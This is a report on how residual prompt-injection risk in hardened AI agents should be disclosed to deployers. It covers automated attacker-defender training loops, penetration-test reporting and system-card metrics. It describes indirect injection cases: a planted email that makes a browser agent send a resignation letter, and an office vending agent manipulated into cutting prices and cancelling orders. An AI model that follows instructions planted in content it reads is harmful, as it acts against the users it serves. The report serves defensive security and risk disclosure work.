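# Communicating residual risk to deployers after automated hardening of AI agents

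## What automated hardening does and why some risk remains

An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks by using tools, such as a browser, an email account, a code editor or a payment system. The developer builds the agent, and the deployer uses it in its own business or offers it to customers. Agents are worth attacking because they read material that strangers can write, and then act. In automated hardening, an automated attacker searches for weaknesses in an agent, and the developer changes the agent or its safeguards (protections outside the model, such as filters on incoming content) to make those weaknesses harder to exploit. This lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. The deployer bears the remaining risk but normally saw none of the search, so it depends on an assessor, who tests the hardened agent and reports the result. The assessor may work for the developer or for an outside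 organisation.

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can view pages, click and type as its user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which someone plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write a routine out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter on the user's behalf.

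Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types them to the agent, and indirect when they are in content the agent reads, such as an email or a webpage. The attacker in the Atlas case needed neither a password nor a flaw in the browser's code. If a law firm gave its staff such an agent, OpenAI would be the developer and the firm the deployer. The firm would want to know how often an email like this works, and whether anyone had tried one on an agent with access to client files.

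### The hardening loop

OpenAI's own automated attacker found the resignation attack, and the company used it to harden Atlas further. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success so that the behavior that led to it becomes more likely. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the target agent as if the agent had encountered the injection during a task, then returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and repeats the simulation several times before choosing a final version. A trace carries far more information than a pass or fail result. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so outsiders do not get these traces, and the company counts on this advantage to find attacks before anyone else does.

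OpenAI then uses successful attacks to train new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently work. By December 2025, it had sent one such version to every Atlas user. It also fixes gaps that attacks expose outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the safety instructions the model receives with its task. When OpenAI sees a new technique in real attacks, it can add that to the loop. Most earlier automated searches got a model to print a particular string or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its search has produced harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that its human red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had not come up with.

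### Training the attacker and the defenders together

A model trained on a limited set of attacks tends to learn little beyond those attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play to avoid this problem. The attacker and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time, so progress on one side makes the other side's task harder. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

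In each round, the training system samples a conversation, a set of files and one defender. It then picks where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red, the attacker, experiments on the defender through a query tool and submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that broke the rules. If the attack passes, the system inserts it, lets the defender continue from that point, and then scores and updates both GPT-Red and the defender.

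The attacker earns its reward only if the attack stays within its limits and achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the injected instructions and finish the user's original task, so a defender that refused everything would score badly.

The limits come from a threat model, which describes what an attacker can see, what it can change and what it is after. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes gets the full trace in return. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's shorter account, adds that each training environment has its own version of these limits. In one, GPT-Red may change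 part of a local file; in others, a webpage banner or the body of an email. GPT-Red therefore knows more than a real attacker, who rarely gets to read the user's request, but it can change less, because a real attacker is not confined to one document.

The range of attacks such a search finds depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. When Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, but with many defenders it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one trial against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always work on the other eight.

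OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became far more resistant to GPT-Red than earlier models were. In a harder test, using scenarios and classes of attack that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set. According to the paper, noisy labels can put a perfect score out of reach, but it does not say how much of the shortfall comes from such grading errors. The history of the hardening is also unclear, because the paper dates the use of GPT-Red's precursors from GPT-5.2 and the company's summary dates it from GPT-5.3.

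### Loops that leave the model unchanged

Hardening can be done without changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pits a red agent against a blue agent on a web-based pharmacy management system with ten known vulnerabilities. The red agent probes the running application and reports each exploit that works. The blue agent uses the report to find and patch the faulty code, then restarts the service, and the red agent attacks the patched version. Neither agent keeps any memory between rounds, but the fixes accumulate in the application, and each patch rules out some of the attacks that worked before.

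A repair counts as a success only if the exploit now fails and the service still runs. In a comparison set-up where the agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of repairs stopped the attack by breaking the service. RvB broke no services, and by the fifth round its defence succeeded in 90% of cases. The same approach did much less well on a guardrail, a rule-based filter meant to stop people from talking a chatbot into harmful answers. After four rounds of new rules, the guardrail blocked 45% of the red agent's latest attacks, up from none, although the average number of turns the red agent needed to get through rose from 1.5 to about 11.

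*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that applies a similar loop to an agent's harness, the software that controls what the model sees and turns its output into actions. HARD runs the agent against a batch of attacks and collects the runs in which the agent did something unsafe or failed at its task. A language model then sorts these failures by whether the repair belongs in a written policy that becomes part of the model's context or in a rule that checks actions before they execute. Another model rewrites the policy or rule, and the next batch begins. A deployer could in principle run this loop, since it doesn't require access to the weights. The deployed agent may then differ from the one the developer tested.

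### Residual risk and where it comes from

NIST, the US standards agency, defines residual risk in its glossary as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Its *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework that is now under revision, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Training an agent to resist injections aims to lower the likelihood. The consequences depend mostly on what the deployer lets the agent do, so a rare failure in an agent that can pay invoices may matter more than a common one in an agent that can only summarise news.

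Under the same framework, organisations should document residual risks for "downstream acquirers" as well as end users. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces the framework's definition of these risks: "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Taken literally, that would leave out risks that the developer has reduced but not removed. Those are most of what there is to report for hardened agents, so the glossary's definition is the better one to use.

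Some residual risk comes from known weaknesses, which a developer can at least list. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, but new safeguards were still in testing when it published the result. A developer may also hold back a fix because it would make the agent much less useful. In one of Ruan and colleagues' HARD experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote the new defences. The success rate of attacks through the agent's stored memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%, a loss few deployers would accept.

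Nobody can list the weaknesses that the attacker failed to find. A search ends when it runs out of budget or stops making progress, and neither means that the agent has no weaknesses left. RvB's code-repair loop, for example, stops after five rounds, or earlier if the number of vulnerabilities has not changed for three. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method against prompt injection, tested its own defended models with an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attacks in response to how the agent behaves. For most configurations, the attacker's reward stayed at zero throughout. The paper does not present this as proof of robustness, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The attacker had no successes to learn from, so it never began to improve.

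Other people may find attacks that the developer's search missed. Six months after OpenAI described how it hardened Atlas, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails. GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on a shared set of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that humans may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not generate.

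Some risk also remains because the search was not set up to find every threat. GPT-Red had less training on attacks through images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attempts to extract forbidden content. Such a search can also entirely miss flaws in the ordinary software around the model, which training the model to ignore injected instructions does not repair. For example, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview, since patched, that let crafted content get around the restrictions of a protective mode and expose chat data. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework for agents, adds that risks can arise when two or more capabilities interact. An assessor who tests web search and email separately may miss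 what an agent can leak when it has both.

Finally, an accurate test result can become wrong within months if the developer ships a new version, the deployer connects another tool, or attackers improve their methods. NIST notes that a risk may be dormant at one stage of a system's life and grow as the system evolves, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what emerges in real use.

### Why fixing one attack leaves its variants open

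A patch to conventional software can sometimes fix a flaw permanently by removing the faulty code that every version of the attack relied on. When an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, there is no such code to remove. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of language, and training only makes it less likely to confuse them. An attacker can rephrase the planted instructions in endlessly many ways. Training on a few thousand of these phrasings changes the model's behaviour on them and on some similar ones, but nobody can say in advance which similar ones.

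In HARD's formal description, the system looks at each step for the smallest change to the harness that resolves the failures it has just observed. The change does not have to stop any other attack. Ruan and colleagues' results are much what one would expect from this. Against fixed direct injections, HARD cut the attack success rate (the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached its goal) from 66.3% to 12.1% according to the paper's results table, or to 15.4% according to its text, a reduction of roughly four fifths in either case. Against an attacker that kept refining its prompts, the rate fell only from 36.1% to 26.5%, or by about a quarter.

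The gap between a defence's results on fixed attacks and on adaptive ones can be far wider. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) judged Meta-SecAlign the best-defended open model of its day. Its developers had reported single-digit attack success rates against fixed attacks, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to training on weak simulated attacks built from a static template, and partly to a training objective that kept the model close to its undefended original, even on inputs that contained an injection. RvB's guardrail also shows this gap. The version that blocked 45% of its own attacker's latest attempts scored 99% on prompts from a public benchmark, up from 96% before any hardening.

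Hardening is still useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model against much stronger attacks and corrected the objective so that the target response to an injected input was the undefended model's answer to the same input without the injection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Much of the resistance therefore carries over to attacks the model never saw in training, but not all of it. Limits on what the agent may do can hold up better than attempts to recognise an attack, since a limit does not depend on how the attack is worded. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had almost entirely stopped fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. An adaptive attacker got through all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges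 while it runs.

### What a deployer can infer from "hardened"

Security professionals use "hardening" in two senses. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Hardening* (2025) cites a NIST publication that defines it as a process "intended to eliminate a means of attack", but the foundation itself applies the word to anything that reduces vulnerabilities. A deployer used to servers may well have the first sense in mind, since switching off an unneeded service eliminates the attacks that depended on it. Hardening an agent against prompt injection can only reduce its vulnerability, and OpenAI considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

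In the weak sense, "hardened" can apply to almost anything. Meta-SecAlign and the model from Chen and colleagues are both hardened, yet one fails about nine times as often as the other under the same attack. A deployer also can't tell from the word who attacked the agent, how many tries they had, or whether the agent had the tools the deployer plans to give it. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how a system will be used, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not foresee. The law firm whose agent can access client files is in this position, because OpenAI would not know about the files and the firm would not know whether anyone had attacked an agent with access to similar ones.

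## What penetration-test reports disclose, and which of their rules fit AI agents

Buyers of conventional software and online services also need to know who attacked a product, how hard they tried and what they were allowed to test. They usually learn this from the report on a penetration test, in which security testers attack a system with its owner's consent. Some conventions for these reports supply information that the word "hardened" leaves out, but others assume a kind of flaw that agents mostly don't have.

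NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the testers and the owner agree on goals and rules. In discovery, the testers map the system and compare what they find with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the suspected flaws, and any access they gain lets them go back and discover more. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The attack phase separates a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, which only lists flaws that may exist.

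The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015, revised 2017), written for businesses that handle card payments, describes penetration testing as essentially manual. Running an automated tool alone does not meet the council's requirement, because a person has to interpret the output and judge the real risk. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red does far more than those tools did, but a person still has to decide what its successful attacks mean for a particular business.

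### What goes into the report

The report states its scope, which is what the testers attacked. Scarfone and colleagues' template for planning a test also has an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone. The PCI guidance uses an invented case to show how scope is decided. A clothing retailer runs three online shops. The second and third share the same code, so the tester only samples the third to confirm that it matches the second. The tester doesn't test the staging servers, which can't be reached from the internet. During the test, the tester finds a disaster-recovery site that wasn't on the original list, and the retailer adds it.

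Before a penetration test begins, the tester and client agree on rules of engagement, including permitted hours and techniques and what to do if something breaks. These rules affect what the test finds. In the retailer's case, testing happens only outside peak hours and can end once the tester extracts data from either database or gains command-line access to a web server. Because testing can end after one such success, the report may list only one of several serious flaws.

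The result of a test depends just as much on the access the tester starts with. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a tester playing an outsider gets little more than a range of network addresses, while one playing an insider starts with the access of an ordinary employee or an administrator. A clean result from an outsider's position is therefore weak evidence about what an employee could do. The PCI Security Standards Council urges organisations to supply login details for each type of user, so that the tester can check whether any type can reach data it shouldn't.

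The report also gives the test's dates, methods and tools. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting*, a practitioners' guide, adds the "strength" of the test. Its list also includes the targets the testers failed to exploit and the countermeasures that worked. Readers need these to judge whether attacks failed because the defence was strong or because the test was short.

The report then describes each finding and gives the affected targets, the evidence, a suggested fix and a severity rating. The PCI guidance recommends including weaknesses that the tester noticed but did not exploit. If the owner repairs the flaws, the tester attacks again and writes a retest report with the dates of both tests, the original findings and the new results.

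Penetration-test reports list their limitations in a separate section. *Reporting*, a chapter in the web security testing guide from the non-profit OWASP, gives the usual ones: out-of-bounds areas, broken functionality, and too little cooperation, time or access. Its sample disclaimer describes the test as a "point in time" assessment and does not guarantee that the testers found every problem. Scarfone and colleagues also call an assessment a snapshot, and they note that testers usually work to a timetable while real attackers do not. To address this, the current payment card industry (PCI) standard, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, requires a new internal test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change.

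### What the shorter versions leave out

Customers seldom see the full report because it explains how to break into the system, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that such details would give an adversary a blueprint. The owner tends to share an executive summary or an attestation letter instead, both of which omit information a customer would need to judge the risk.

The executive summary is for managers, so OWASP advises testers to describe the business impact there and leave the technical details for later. The PCI outline includes a brief account of the scope and major findings in the summary, but puts the limitations in a separate section. A customer who receives only the summary may therefore learn that the testers found two medium-severity flaws without learning that they had three days and no login. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard condenses the results further, into an overall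 risk score. In its example, the client scores seven, an "elevated" risk, because the testers found one high-risk flaw and several medium ones, and a directed attack succeeded.

An earlier version of OWASP's *Reporting* recommends telling executives plainly that the severity ratings are an input to their own risk process, since the tester doesn't know what threats the organisation faces or how much a break-in would harm it. The newer version drops this caution, which matters even more when the summary goes to a customer, whose business the tester may know nothing about.

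An attestation letter, which the testing firm writes for its client to show to others, is shorter still. It usually confirms little more than that the firm tested a named product between certain dates, and sometimes adds that the client has fixed the serious findings. It omits the evidence needed to reproduce a finding, and normally the method and limitations too. Automated testing products make similar cuts. Ethiack's *OWASP Top 10 Report*, part of the testing vendor's documentation, describes a compliance report that omits the raw requests and responses included in the vendor's technical report.

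A customer can sometimes get only a letter. Under the PCI guidance, a business using a hosted service should generally leave the provider's management portals out of its own test, because the provider has to test them and give customers "evidence or attestation of validation". A deployer whose agent runs on the developer's servers is in much the same position.

In the retailer's case, the tester finds a way to knock the shops offline and discovers that intrusion prevention is not running at the disaster-recovery site. The guidance describes both as serious problems for a retailer, but they fall outside the card-security rules, so the retailer could get a clean report without fixing either. A letter stating that an agent "passed" a prompt-injection test could hide the same kind of gap if, say, the assessor counted leaked data, but not wasted money, as a failure.

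The PCI Security Standards Council offers a checklist for judging a full report. It covers whether the testers were independent of the people who manage the system, how they determined the scope, what constraints they worked under and whether anything interfered with the test. A deployer could ask the same questions of a developer who offers only a letter.

### How other fields hand on remaining risk

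A penetration-test report is written mainly for the organisation that can fix the flaws. It has no standard place to tell a customer what risk remains and what to do about it. The fields of auditing, product certification and medical devices have each developed a standard place for this information.

A SOC 2 report is an audit report on a service provider, such as a cloud host, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider's description of its system includes the controls that it assumes its customers will operate (complementary user entity controls). A payroll service, for example, may assume that each customer promptly removes the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor does not check whether customers do this, and a customer that doesn't may lack the protection that the report describes. Listing these controls would also work well for AI agents.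 If a developer measured an agent's attack success rate while the agent asked for confirmation before every payment, the disclosure should list keeping that confirmation on as the deployer's control.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, similarly uses a document called a security target. It lists the threats the product counters and the assumptions about its environment, such as trustworthy administrators or a locked server room. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, so a product may lose some of its protection wherever one is false.

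The weakness of this approach is that a vendor can exclude difficult threats by assuming they won't occur. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation against a profile that assumed a well-managed and non-hostile community of users, which was a poor description of conditions on the open internet. The equivalent for an agent would be to assume that it reads only trusted content. That would exclude indirect prompt injection, so a law firm that receives email from strangers could not rely on the result. A deployer should probably read the assumptions before the test scores.

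ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, comes closest to what an agent's deployer needs. A manufacturer first tries to make the design safe, then adds protective measures, then gives users safety information. Once it has judged the overall residual risk acceptable, it must tell users about the significant risks that remain. The standard's companion guidance distinguishes safety information, which covers what users should do or avoid, from disclosure of residual risk, which describes what can still go wrong so that users can weigh it against the benefit. Agent developers often confuse the two. For an agent, "Do not connect the agent to a payment system" is safety information, and a statement of how often planted emails still succeed is disclosure of residual risk. If the law firm is told only to supervise its agent carefully, it has no way to decide whether to use the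 agent at all.

The analogy with medical devices is limited. A device maker judges a device's residual risk against an intended use, such as infusing a drug at a set rate, but a general-purpose agent may have thousands of uses, and its developer cannot weigh the benefit of each. The deployer has to make more of that judgement, which is a reason to disclose more than a device leaflet would.

For the card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024) clarifies that service providers must document responsibilities for customers only if the service meets some of the customers' PCI requirements or may affect the security of their card data. Providers can follow this rule without disclosing any risk that remains after everyone has met those responsibilities.

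### Scope, access and limitations carry over

Most of what a penetration-test report records about the conditions of the test has a direct equivalent for agents, although the units change.

| Part of the report | Penetration test | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Networks, applications and excluded systems | Tasks, tools, data sources and the places where an attacker could plant text |
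| Access | Outsider, or insider with a particular account | What the attacker could read and change, and whether it saw the agent's reasoning |
| Effort | Days of work and permitted hours | Attempts per scenario, computing budget and hours of human testing |
| Protections | Intrusion prevention on or off | Safeguards on or off |
| Limitations | Untested systems, restricted techniques | Untested tools, languages, attack routes and lengths of conversation |

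The rule on disclosing testing effort needs the most adapting for AI agents, because an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. The attack success rate that Chen and colleagues reported for their hardened model would mean little without the number of attempts.

The choice of tools also limits what an assessor can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks let a tester try the doors, but they would look suspicious if the same tester were trying to talk their way past the staff. Likewise, an attacker limited to a single text message will miss attacks that arrive in images or build up over a conversation. A report that names the attacker's tools therefore gives a deployer a rough idea of which attacks the test would have missed.

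Recent AI guidance asks for more detail about limitations than penetration testers usually provide. *AI security testing*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, tells assessors to decide in advance which layers of the system they will test and how deeply, and to report untested categories of threat explicitly. It treats a gap in coverage as a finding, so an untested route appears next to the successful attacks, where a deployer is more likely to notice it than in a disclaimer at the front.

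The PCI guidance recommends configuring intrusion prevention so that it does not interfere with the test, because the point is to learn whether the service would withstand an attack if that protection failed. OWASP's AI guidance instead recommends attacking the whole system with its filters in place, as in production. Both approaches are sensible. Testing without the safeguards shows how much the deployer depends on them, while testing with them shows roughly what an attacker would face. If the assessor can run only one test, the one with safeguards is closer to what a deployer will experience, provided that the deployer runs the same safeguards.

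### "Fixed and retested" does not carry over unchanged

In conventional testing, a retest is good evidence that a repair worked. The current PCI standard requires one after an organisation corrects an exploitable flaw, according to WithPCI's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected*. Scarfone and colleagues add that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. If a request that used to open the database now returns an error, the flaw is probably fixed.

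An agent may resist an attack once and fall for the same attack a minute later. If an injection works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten retests in a row will all come back clean about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), even though nothing has been fixed. OWASP therefore asks AI assessors to run each test several times and report how often a finding reproduces, instead of a single pass or fail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that an attack success rate is specific to the session that produced it, so a second auditor may not get the same figure. It suggests using a series of runs as a benchmark.

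Even if the original attack failed in a hundred retests, that would show only that the agent now resists that wording. Web applications have a mild form of this problem. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a flaw in one part of an application may recur elsewhere, and asks the owner to look for other instances. The owner can search the code for them, but nobody can search a model that way. A retest that used only the original attacks would not have shown how much less effective HARD's defences were against an adaptive attacker.

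Under the PCI guidance, testers should retest every change, but whether they must repeat the whole test depends on how risky the changes are. A patch to one function may leave the rest of a program untouched, but repairing an agent by further training adjusts the weights that produce all of its behaviour, so attacks that failed before the repair could succeed after it. Repeating the whole test is therefore the safer default for a retrained model.

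A useful retest entry for an agent would therefore report how often the original attacks still work over many runs, how often a fresh adaptive attacker succeeds with the same budget, whether attacks that previously failed still fail, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Because "fixed" would overstate the outcome, the entry should give the change in success rate, such as "reduced from 30% to 4% under the same attacker" (invented figures), so the deployer can see what risk remains.

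### Severity scores fit badly

Penetration testers often rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The score combines answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account, and how badly it would damage confidentiality. Users can adjust the score for their own environment. Under the PCI guidance, testers who do this should record their reasoning.

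CVSS fits agents poorly in two ways. It has no field for how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds once in 500 attempts could score the same as one that succeeds every time. The damage also depends heavily on which tools the deployer has connected. Adjusting a base score might capture some of this, but the base score is of little use when the deployer's environment determines most of the harm.

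OWASP proposes ranking findings about agents by other factors: how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. These factors describe an agent's failures better, but a developer can rarely assess them for a deployer it has never met. The developer has the same problem with the likelihood of an attack. For indirect injection, OWASP ties likelihood to the attacker's chances of getting altered content into the agent's input unnoticed, and those chances differ greatly between an agent that reads a public inbox and one that reads only an internal database.

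So the assessor would do better to report the components of severity separately than to merge them into a single rating such as "medium". The assessor can measure the attack success rate and say which permissions the attack needed and what it achieved. The deployer can then work out the severity from its own exposure and permissions. OWASP also warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they were rare in testing, and a combined score makes that mistake easy.

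### What AI red-teaming guidance adds

Under OWASP's AI guidance, assessors should report not only rates and coverage gaps but also separate results for parts of the agent that a single headline figure would combine. They should test single messages and longer conversations separately, because an agent that resists an attack in one message may comply over ten turns. They should also send forged tool calls directly to the access controls, bypassing the model. If only an instruction in the prompt forbids the agent to delete files, an injection may override it, whereas a check in the software will block the deletion whatever the model decides. Which of these protections an agent has may matter more to a deployer than a difference of several percentage points in attack success rate.

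OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* helps buyers judge both consultants and automated tools, whether the system being tested is a simple chatbot or an agent that uses tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the criteria favour reproducible tests, human verification of severe findings, and logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. Warning signs include scores that nobody can explain, stock jailbreak prompts passed off as original work, and claims of complete coverage. Vendors that examine only the model's written output and ignore its tool calls also rate poorly. A deployer could use the same criteria to judge an assessment that the developer commissioned.

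This guidance works best when the organisation that commissions the test also runs the agent. OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, but a developer with thousands of deployers has no single production configuration to copy. OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection has the assessor set aside attacks whose risk the organisation would accept. That saves effort when the organisation will bear the loss itself. When a developer does this on behalf of deployers, it excludes attacks whose risk some of them might not have accepted, and deployers can't tell from the resulting success rate that those attacks were left out. A developer that follows this procedure should tell its deployers which attacks it set aside, and why.

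## How AI developers' system cards report agent security

A deployer that uses a well-known AI model can usually start from the developer's system card, a published report on a model or product with its test results and known limits. System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, stating its intended use, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. Model cards were intended for software engineers, policymakers and people the model might affect, and a page or two could be enough for all of these readers when a program had only one task.

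System cards for general-purpose models can be long. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 ran to dozens of pages and covered the usage rules and filters around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 was 212 pages long, VentureBeat reported. Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company says it hopes that more information on training data and intended uses will help developers who build on the model.

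Deployers are only one audience for system cards. Much of a long card covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, or might deceive the people overseeing it, which matters most to governments and safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the major cards as they appear, skips many items in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), explaining that they "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong". The coverage of agent security can be short. Prompt injection takes up about ten pages in one of Anthropic's cards, but only a few paragraphs and two charts in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

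Cards have also arrived late. At the May 2024 Seoul summit, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Almost a year later, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, which a Google spokesperson called "forthcoming". A business that adopted the model that week had only Google's assurance that the company had tested it.

### What each developer measures

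The newest cards from Anthropic and OpenAI cover Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2, both from November 2026. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic still gives prompt injection its own section. The table below compares ways of reporting, mostly from slightly earlier cards, so it does not rank the models now available. In the table, connectors link an agent to a user's other applications, such as email or cloud storage, and a computer-use agent operates a screen by clicking and typing.

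| Document | What the attacks were | How the developer counts results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Injections by surface, including coding and computer use | Success after up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Injections in coding, computer use and browser use, plus an outside benchmark | Share of browser scenarios, and success within 15 attempts on the outside benchmark |
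| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Known injections arriving through connectors | One score per model, with no number of attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-Red's injections, plus an outside benchmark for coding, tool use and computer use | Average per query for GPT-Red, and success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts on the outside benchmark |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 (adversarial-robustness section) | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological harm | Severity of a jailbreak as well as resistance to it |
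| Meta, Llama 4 model card, 2025 | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse | No success rate for prompt injection |

Anthropic's breakdown by surface is the most useful of these to a deployer, because results can differ greatly between surfaces. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases (57.1% with safeguards). A company that wanted a coding assistant and one that wanted an agent to fill in web forms should have drawn opposite conclusions from the card, and an overall average would have misled both. Anthropic also varies the attackers, with headings that include outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people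 who find attacks that work.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports two main results for indirect injection, which suggest different degrees of improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Against GPT-Red, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. The ratios are not strictly comparable because the first test counts individual queries and the second allows up to 15 attempts. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is the better guide to how the agent would fare against outside attackers.

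In the same card, OpenAI reports more carefully on jailbreaks, which are user prompts that try to get forbidden help from the model. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from a held-out attacker, one whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training, and it gave 95% confidence intervals. The passage on prompt injection mentions neither a held-out attacker nor confidence intervals. Both are just as easy to provide for injection, so a deployer can reasonably ask for them.

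The adversarial-robustness section of Google DeepMind's newest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers jailbreaks, first for cyberattacks and then for chemical and biological harm. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the potential victims are usually other people, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. A high score for jailbreak resistance would reassure a government worried about weapons, but it would be weak evidence of whether a planted email could make a law firm's agent forward client files. Google also studies indirect injection, and its researchers continuously run a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

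Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers, so the Llama 4 card leaves the protection of the finished system largely to whoever builds it. It refers builders to separate filters, including one that detects prompt injections. The card is clear about who is responsible for security, but it gives deployers no baseline measurement of it.

A system card for a model family can also hide differences between its members. OpenAI sells cheaper models alongside Astra, and an October update reported that one of them, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If this is the same test used for Astra, as it appears to be, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra. A deployer that read about Astra's robustness and then chose Sol to save money would be relying on a figure that doesn't apply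 to Sol.

### Retired benchmarks

Developers keep replacing the tests they use to measure agent security. Anthropic dropped the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which it had used to measure prompt injection, because recent models had saturated it, meaning they scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI gave the same reason in September 2026 for dropping two of its tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling".

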